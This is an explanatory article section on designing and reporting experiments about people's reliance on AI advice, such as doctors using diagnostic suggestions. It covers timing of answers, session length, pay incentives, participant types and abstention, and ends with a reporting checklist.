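A statistically sound experiment can still differ from real use in ways that change the result. For example, it may ask people for an initial answer before showing them the advice. This helps separate people who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it. But according to *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), it also shows participants that someone is tracking whether they follow the advice. This was useful in that experiment, which was about how people want to appear to others. In the doctors' experiment it could be a drawback, since doctors who feel watched may follow the model less.

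Kokje and colleagues tested one form of delayed advice with 86 people. In one condition, people saw the AI's prediction with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, but people who answered first did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They seem to have done worse because, when they had made the same mistake as the AI, nothing prompted them to reconsider.

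The doctors' experiment doesn't need initial answers to measure accuracy, because the unaided group shows how accurate doctors are without the model. Researchers who want to calculate RAIR and RSR could ask a random half of each group to answer first, then check whether answering first changes the effect of the display.

Another way to get both an unaided and an aided answer from each person is to collect them some time apart. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task with AI two weeks later. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice appeared to overturn an estimate that had been right. But experts may change their estimates over two weeks without any advice. A group that worked unaided both times would show how often that happens.

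Long sessions may increase reliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list earlier experiments on over-reliance that gave each person 20 to 50 tasks. They asked 47 people to identify occupations from 50 short biographies, with one wrong AI prediction in every five. Over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies in most conditions, while people spent less and less time on each biography.

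Splitting the 50 tasks into ten short sessions, at least an hour apart, did not clearly help, and some participants found so many sessions annoying. People may have grown tired or come to trust the AI with experience, but the experiment had too few participants to show which. Researchers can at least randomise the order of the cases and report whether the effect of a display changes between the beginning and end of a session.

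### Pay and participants

Online participants may lose a few cents or nothing when they make a mistake, while a doctor's mistake can harm a patient. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Only 47 mentioned both a basic payment and a bonus, and researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

Evidence on whether bonuses matter is mixed. In Beck's experiment, a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. In one of Marcoccia's experiments, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 without the money, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. The AI was almost always wrong, so people gained by ignoring it. The penalty for wrong answers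 or the reminders may explain why money mattered more in this experiment than in Beck's.

A bonus for accuracy can also reward people for relying on the AI, which is the behaviour being studied. Lu and colleagues paid 5 cents for each right answer to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. Their model was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so someone who copied every suggestion without reading the reviews would have earned 75 cents of a possible dollar. Researchers could avoid this by paying more for right answers on cases where the model is wrong, but participants might then guess that the suggestions were unreliable.

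Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should tell participants the rule for scoring their decisions and pay them by that same rule. If researchers score a missed clot as ten times as bad as a false alarm but pay the same amount for every right answer, a participant who maximises their pay will seem too reluctant to diagnose a clot. Of the studies they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI, and only 10 of those gave participants enough information in at least one condition to work out the best decision.

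Crowd workers may also respond to advice differently from professionals. Among Rosbach's pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon right answers more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. The experiment included no crowd workers, so it can't show how well findings transfer between the two groups.

A large online experiment can estimate an interaction that a study of doctors would be too small to detect. Researchers could then run a smaller version with doctors to see whether the main effects are similar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* recommends describing participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis, which would help readers judge how far the results apply to other users.

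### Permission to say "I don't know"

Emergency doctors can order another test or ask a specialist before naming a diagnosis, but most experiments on advice require participants to give an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether advice affects people's willingness to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed them to decline to answer. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong on these questions.

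In the second experiment, 310 people answered six questions, and about half of them could choose to see one of three wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. People without AI gave no real answer to 44% of the questions, mostly by writing something like "I don't know" or leaving the space blank. People with access to AI did so for 3%. In a later experiment that showed the AI's answer automatically, the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

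Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the harm. The table gives results from one of the later experiments, for the groups with no money at stake.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| With access to AI | 11% | 87% | 2% |

The share of right answers fell by 17 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers rose by 47. If a wrong diagnosis is worse than a delay, an experiment that forces everyone to answer will miss much of the harm. These questions were an extreme case, though. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people are as unwilling to withhold an answer when the AI is usually right.

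The way researchers ask questions can also change how often people abstain. In the experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every question, people with no AI help and no money at stake withheld only 17% of answers, about half the rate in the later experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for the rating encouraged guessing.

A doctor who chooses "none of these" from a list of suggested diagnoses believes the list has missed the right one, whereas a doctor who chooses "I don't know" has no firm belief. Offering "none of these" only to doctors who see three suggestions would remind them, but not the others, that the model can miss something. A fairer design would give all five groups the same blank box for a diagnosis, with an "I need more information" button beside it.

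Researchers must also decide how to score an abstention. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores zero, a person should answer only when more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold is 75%. Doctors need to know the rule in advance, or some will guess when unsure while others abstain.

### A reporting checklist

A report of such an experiment should include:

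- an image of every display, with the number of words on each and how long people spent reading it;
- the accuracy of the model's first suggestion and the coverage of its lists on the cases that people judged;
- the source and frequency of the model's errors, and how often the right answer stayed on the list when the first suggestion was wrong;
- the accuracy of unaided people and of the model alone on the same cases;
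- results for each group, separated by whether the right answer was first, lower down or missing;
- the numbers of people, cases and decisions, and how the analysis allowed for repeated decisions and shared cases;
- the preregistered main outcome, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, and every outcome the researchers tested;
- when people answered, when they saw the advice, and how many cases they judged in a session;
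- who took part, what they knew about the subject and AI, how the researchers paid them and what they knew about the scoring;
- whether people could give another answer or none, how often they did so in each group, and how the researchers scored it.
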